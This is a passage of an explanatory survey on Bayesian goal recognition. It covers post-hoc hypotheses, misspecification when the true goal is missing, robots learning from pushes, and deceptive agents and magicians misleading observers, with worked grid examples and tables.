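Since every trajectory fits some goal, an observer who invents a goal after seeing the trajectory can easily give it too high a probability. Suppose the observer on the grid sees east, east, north, thinks of the movement-based goal "make exactly these three moves", and gives it a prior of 0.01 from the catch-all's 0.10. The goal has likelihood 1, so its posterior is 0.42. If the observer had reserved the same 0.01 for such goals in advance, they would have had to divide it among all 64 possible three-move sequences, and this goal's posterior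 would be only 0.01.

An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses contains the true one will, with probability 1, eventually make accurate predictions. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that an open-minded Bayesian, who can add hypotheses later, loses this guarantee if new ones can keep arriving forever.

In their example, a process produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise, and the observer's list already includes the true hypothesis. Someone keeps proposing new hypotheses, each of which predicts with certainty that the next outcome will be 0. If the observer repeatedly gives these new hypotheses a posterior noticeably above 0.1, it will keep overestimating the chance of a 0. A small prior does little to prevent this when the new hypotheses fit the past outcomes perfectly, since after ten typical outcomes a prior slightly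 above 1 in 200 is enough for a posterior of 0.1.

Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore propose that the observer set a new hypothesis's likelihood for the old data equal to the probability the observer itself had assigned to those data, so that they count neither for nor against the hypothesis. They also propose limiting the total prior probability available for new hypotheses. With these two rules, the guarantee holds again once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

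On the grid, this makes the observer slower to recognise a real goal. Suppose it thinks of C after the third move and gives it a prior of 0.01 from the catch-all. If it counts the first three moves as evidence for C, the posterior of C is 0.12 at that point and 0.96 when the agent arrives. If it doesn't count them, the posteriors are 0.01 and 0.65. The contrived goal gains no support from the later moves, because it doesn't predict any of them.

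The observer doesn't need to refuse credit if it would have given C the same prior before seeing any moves. This is true in Block Words, where each word's prior comes from how common it is. The moves affect which words the program tries first, but not their priors.

When a language model scores the goals, it can be hard to tell what the prior was. BALI's language model scores each dish by how well it matches everything the person has said and done. If a program used such a score as a prior and then multiplied it by the likelihood of the same actions, it would count those actions twice. It could avoid this by getting each goal's prior from a separate query that leaves out those actions.

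## How wrong can the inferred goal be when the true goal is missing or hidden?

An observer whose list of possible goals lacks the true one can still become certain of a goal on the list. Statisticians study this problem as misspecification. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls a model correctly specified if one of its hypotheses exactly matches the true probabilities of everything the observer might see, and misspecified otherwise. A missing goal, a wrong map or a wrong error rate makes the observer's model misspecified.

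### Settling on the least bad goal

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that even if every hypothesis is false, the posterior will, under certain conditions, concentrate on a particular set of them as data accumulate. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

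Here *P(x)* is the true probability of observation *x*, and *Q(x)* is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is zero if the two always agree and positive otherwise. As Bervoets and colleagues point out, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence also gives the observations the highest average log probability.

Suppose the agent on the grid sets out from the same square every day, and the observer records only its first move. The observer allows for errors on 10% of moves, so goal A predicts east with probability 0.9 and each other direction with probability 0.033. Goal B does the same for north. The agent actually wants C, which is not on the list, and it starts east on 60% of days and north on 40%. The divergence is 0.75 for A and 1.41 for B, so the posterior of A approaches 1. After 30 days, with 18 moves east and 12 north, the odds in favour of A are about 390 million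 to one.

This near-certainty is no evidence that A is right, because the posterior of A would also approach 1 if the agent did want A. A explains these 30 moves worse than chance does, since a hypothesis that gave each direction a probability of 1/4 would make them three times as probable. The observer could notice the problem from the average log probability of the moves under A, but not from the posterior. That average is −1.42 per day here, and it would be about −0.43 if the agent wanted A.

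If the agent went east and north equally often, A and B would be equally close to the truth. Every move east multiplies the odds in favour of A by 27, and every move north divides them by 27. The observer would therefore keep switching between A and B forever, and would be at least 96% confident in one of them whenever the counts differed. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never settles.

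*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a more general version of the result for independent observations. The theorem assumes that the smallest divergence is finite, but for the strict observer it is infinite, because A and B each give zero probability to something the agent does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the all-zero case. The paper defines 0/0 as 0, which would give every listed goal a posterior of zero, but this is only a convention to keep the formula defined.

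### Taking the true goal off the list

Anschel and Keren tested several recognizers with the true goal missing. Their own recognizer, WoRD, learns from recorded trajectories how agents move towards a destination. For each candidate goal, it generates 50 realistic paths to it, steering them to fit the positions observed so far. A goal's likelihood depends on how closely its finished paths match those positions.

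WoRD was compared with three methods that don't learn from recordings. The first runs a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking something from noisy measurements) for each goal, using reference paths from a hand-written model of how the agent moves. The second uses a particle filter instead, and the third and simplest considers only distance and heading.

In the test, a simulated agent moved around a circular obstacle towards one of two goals. In 200 episodes, 100 for each of these goals, Anschel and Keren removed the agent's true goal from the list of possible goals, leaving the other goal and two more that lay away from its path. Every possible answer was wrong, so an ideal observer would have had little confidence in any of them.

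| Recognizer | Average confidence in its top goal | Episodes with confidence of at least 0.9 | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% | 0.58 |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% | 0.45 |
| Distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% | 0.04 |
| Kalman filter | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

(The figures are for the end of the trajectory. Entropy measures how evenly a recognizer spreads its probability. It is 0 for complete certainty and 1.10 for three equally probable goals.)

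The Kalman-filter observer assigned full probability to a wrong goal every time. Its likelihoods are almost all-or-nothing, so a goal that fits badly can still be vastly more probable than the others, and normalising then gives it full probability.

Anschel and Keren say that WoRD avoids this because it weights each goal by how well the learned paths explain the motion. But WoRD also normalises, so a poor fit to every goal would not by itself lower its confidence. It probably helps that its paths can bend towards the observations, which makes the likelihoods less extreme. Even so, it gave a wrong goal an average probability of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for an even split.

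They also tried the opposite mistake, adding irrelevant goals to a list that contained the true one.

| WoRD's list | Right goal ranked first | Average confidence in its top goal | At least 0.92 confident in a wrong goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two real goals | 93% | 0.91 | 0% |
| With 2 irrelevant goals | 82% | 0.63 | 24% |
| With 6 irrelevant goals | 75% | 0.60 | 30% |

Anschel and Keren welcome the fall in confidence alongside accuracy, but the share of confident mistakes rises from zero to 30%. WoRD was also less confident when six irrelevant goals were added to a complete list (0.60) than when the true goal was missing (0.80). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 0.80 comes only from the end of the trajectory, but they suggest that low confidence is a poor sign of a missing goal. The observers with hand-written models kept a confidence of 1.0 when irrelevant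 goals were added because their reference paths ruled those goals out, but this ability also made them overconfident when the true goal was missing.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have given little warning of this problem. In a simple simulation with three goals, all on the list, the Kalman filter ranked the right goal first 81% of the time, close to WoRD's 85%. With recordings of real pedestrians, the Kalman filter did so 31% of the time and WoRD 66%. The test with the missing goal used only one small artificial environment. Anschel and Keren expect its effects to have the same direction in their other tests, but not the same size.

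### A push that the robot cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied a robot arm that learns from being pushed. In their example, the arm is carrying a cup and a woman pushes it to keep it further from her body. The robot keeps track of its distance from the table but has no concept of distance from people. The push happens to bring the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup carried lower.

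Their remedy relies on the idea that people don't push harder than they need to. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed the things it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here *u* is the actual push, *u\** is the smallest sufficient push, and *k* is the number of directions in which the person could push. Suppose someone who can push in two directions pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. If the robot knows only about height, the smallest sufficient push is 1 straight down, so the estimate is 2/(2 × 9), or 0.11. With a sideways force of only 0.2, the estimate would be 25. A low value suggests that the person wanted something else.

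The robot then estimates the probability *w* that the push was about something it knows, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers had specified. It changes its objectives in proportion:

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \alpha \, w \, (\text{change in features})$$

The features are what the robot keeps track of, such as height, and the weights set how much each one matters. The constant *α* sets how fast the robot learns. If *w* is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. Earlier methods in effect assumed that *w* is always 1.

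Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes by 12 people and found that the estimate was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (*p* = 0.0017). In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot on either the height or the angle of a cup. When the robot's model didn't include the feature being corrected, its movements were significantly closer to what people wanted with the new method than with the old one (*p* = 0.001). When the model did include it, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

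*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended this to complete demonstrations. The robot infers the person's objective and *β* together, much as Fisac and colleagues' drone did. If low values of *β* are most probable under every objective, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

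Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Known to the robot? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Clear, correct answer from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low *β* for every objective |
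| The same, from a different starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The third case is the most worrying. Some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so a wrong objective explained them well and the robot had no sign that anything was missing. Other paths passed close to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again.

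The fourth case is a milder version of the opposite error. By the robot's formula, the best way to stay close to the table is to drop straight down to it, but people lowered the cup gradually, so this objective looked like a poor explanation of their behaviour even though it was on the robot's list.

Bobu and colleagues expect the problem in the third case to become more common as robots consider more objectives, because a wrong one will more often fit by chance. More varied demonstrations can help, since a wrong objective is less likely to fit all of them.

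### Misleading the observer on purpose

An agent that wants to hide its goal can act in a way that fits a different one. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) count behaviour as deceptive if the observer considers some other goal at least as probable as the true one.

A single step east makes a strict observer rule out B permanently, and it adds only two moves to the path of an agent that wants B. If the program keeps its last defined posterior when the agent turns north, it will still assign A a probability of 1 when the agent is standing on B.

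An observer with a noise model can recover from a wrong inference, but the agent can still gradually mislead it. Suppose the observer allows for errors on 10% of moves, and the agent goes some distance east, then four squares north, then west to B.

| Squares east before turning north | Total moves to B | Moves after which the observer favours A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
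| 3 | 10 | 6 |

Each extra square the agent goes east adds two moves to its route and keeps the observer wrong for two more moves. The observer always favours B by the time the agent reaches it, but that may be too late if the observer needed to act earlier.

Masters and colleagues argue that people can stay wrong for longer. They cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to a goal too soon and stuck with it when they should have switched. To imitate this, they changed the usual cost-based formula in two ways. The observer uses its previous posterior as the new prior, and gives the latest evidence a weight of

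$$\beta = e^{\,a - b - c}$$

where *a* is the cost of reaching the currently favoured goal from the agent's previous position, *b* is the cost from its new position, and *c* is the cost of the move between them. A move along an optimal path to the favoured goal gets a weight of 1. On the open grid, a move away from it gets a weight of 0.14, so the observer is much less sensitive to contrary evidence. This is a model of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

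In one example, an agent zigzags between two decoys before reaching its true goal. The table compares the true goal with the more successful decoy.

| Observation | Usual formula: true goal | Decoy | With confirmation bias: true goal | Decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Fifth | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Seventh | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
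| On arrival | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The biased observer still believes the decoy is the goal when the agent has reached its true goal, even though it gave every goal a positive probability throughout. Avoiding zero probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee that an observer will recover from a mistake.

The changed formula is not a correct use of Bayes' rule, because the cost difference already covers the whole remembered trajectory and multiplying by the previous posterior counts earlier moves again. Masters and colleagues want to predict what a fallible person would believe, and they accept that this belief may be wrong. They drew the trajectories themselves to illustrate the model and did not test it on people in this paper.

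The observer can also miss visible evidence. If several events happen at once, it remembers only one, chosen by how noticeable and relevant each is. An event is most relevant if it fits an optimal plan for one of the listed goals. In one example, a real plan and a decoy plan ran at the same time. The decoy events all had a relevance of 1, and the real ones had 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58. The observer remembered only the decoy events and was soon about 99% sure that the decoy goal was the real one.

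A missing goal is even harder to discover because events that serve it tend to have low relevance, so the observer may never store the evidence that would show its list is incomplete. Masters and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why magicians rarely repeat a trick or reveal beforehand how it will end.

Forgetting where the agent started can also mislead the observer. The observer then measures costs from the first position it remembers, so a detour may look like a direct route to the wrong goal.

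### What magicians do

*Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021), a companion paper, treats stage magic as practical evidence about how people infer goals. Magicians deceive audiences who know they are being deceived and could, in principle, see everything that matters. The same routine can work night after night, so the mistakes it exploits must be fairly predictable.

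Every trick has a method, which is what the magician does to make it work, and an effect, which is what the audience believes is happening. Misdirection draws attention away from the method and towards the effect. A loud bang might do this. More subtly, a magician may carry out the method before the trick seems to have begun or after it seems to be over, when people pay less attention.

Magicians also try to give suspicious actions an innocent purpose. A magician who needs to put an object in a pocket might pretend to take something out. The action then has an obvious explanation, so an observer who looks only for unexplained behaviour would notice nothing wrong. A catch-all hypothesis therefore offers little protection against a skilled deceiver, who makes sure that a false goal predicts the behaviour well.

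A magician can change what people remember. In one example, a spectator picks a card and the magician then shuffles the deck. Later, the magician falsely reminds her that the shuffle came first, which makes the trick seem impossible. A goal recognizer with the same false memory would look for plans with the actions in the wrong order.

Masters and colleagues describe a two-player game called MindTrails that requires similar tricks. One player secretly tries to connect two points on a board with red tokens, while the other tries to guess which points and block the way. The first player places some red tokens near other points to suggest a false goal, which differs from only concealing the true one. An agent could leave Masters and Sardina's recognizer uncertain by walking in circles, but to make it assign a high probability to a false goal, the agent would have to behave as if it wanted that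 goal.

### Comparing the rules

The table applies six rules to the grid. In the first case, the agent walks straight to A. In the next two, it takes a shortest path to C, which is not on the list. It goes east twice and north four times in one, and north twice, east twice and north twice in the other. In the last case, the agent wants A but makes one mistake, going east, east, north.

| Rule | Straight to A: probability not given to A | To C, east first: top listed goal | To C, north first: top listed goal | One mistake: probability of A |
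| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict observer, keeping the last defined posterior | 0 | A, 1 | B, 1 | 1 |
| Fixed error rate of 10% | under 0.001 | B, 0.95 | B, 0.997 | 0.97 |
| 2010 cost formula, *β* = 1 | under 0.001 | B, 0.98 | B, 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Masters and Sardina, *γ* = 2 | under 0.001 | B, 0.73 | B, 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Inferring *β* from four values | 0.004 | B, 0.72 | B, 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fixed error rate with a random catch-all (prior 0.10) | 0.001 | B, 0.54 | B, 0.83 | 0.86 |

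(All listed goals are wrong in the two cases where the agent goes to C. If the strict observer reported the all-zero case instead of keeping its last posterior, it would give no probabilities in the last three cases.)

When the true goal is on the list and the agent goes straight to it, every rule is almost perfect, so such a test can't show which rule is safest. The rules differ much more when the true goal is missing. Masters and Sardina's formula gives the wrong goal less probability than a fixed error rate does, but it also gives the right goal less probability after a single mistake. Keeping the last posterior looks best after a mistake only because the agent made two correct moves first. If its first move had been north, the strict observer would have been certain of B.

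The two routes to C are equally short, but the catch-all rule gives B a probability of 0.54 for one and 0.83 for the other. The second route begins along the shortest path to B, so B explains it better. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose measuring this sensitivity, under the name resilience, by giving a recognizer several sequences of observations for the same goal. The two cost-based formulas do well here by that standard because they give the same answer for both routes, even though the answer is wrong.
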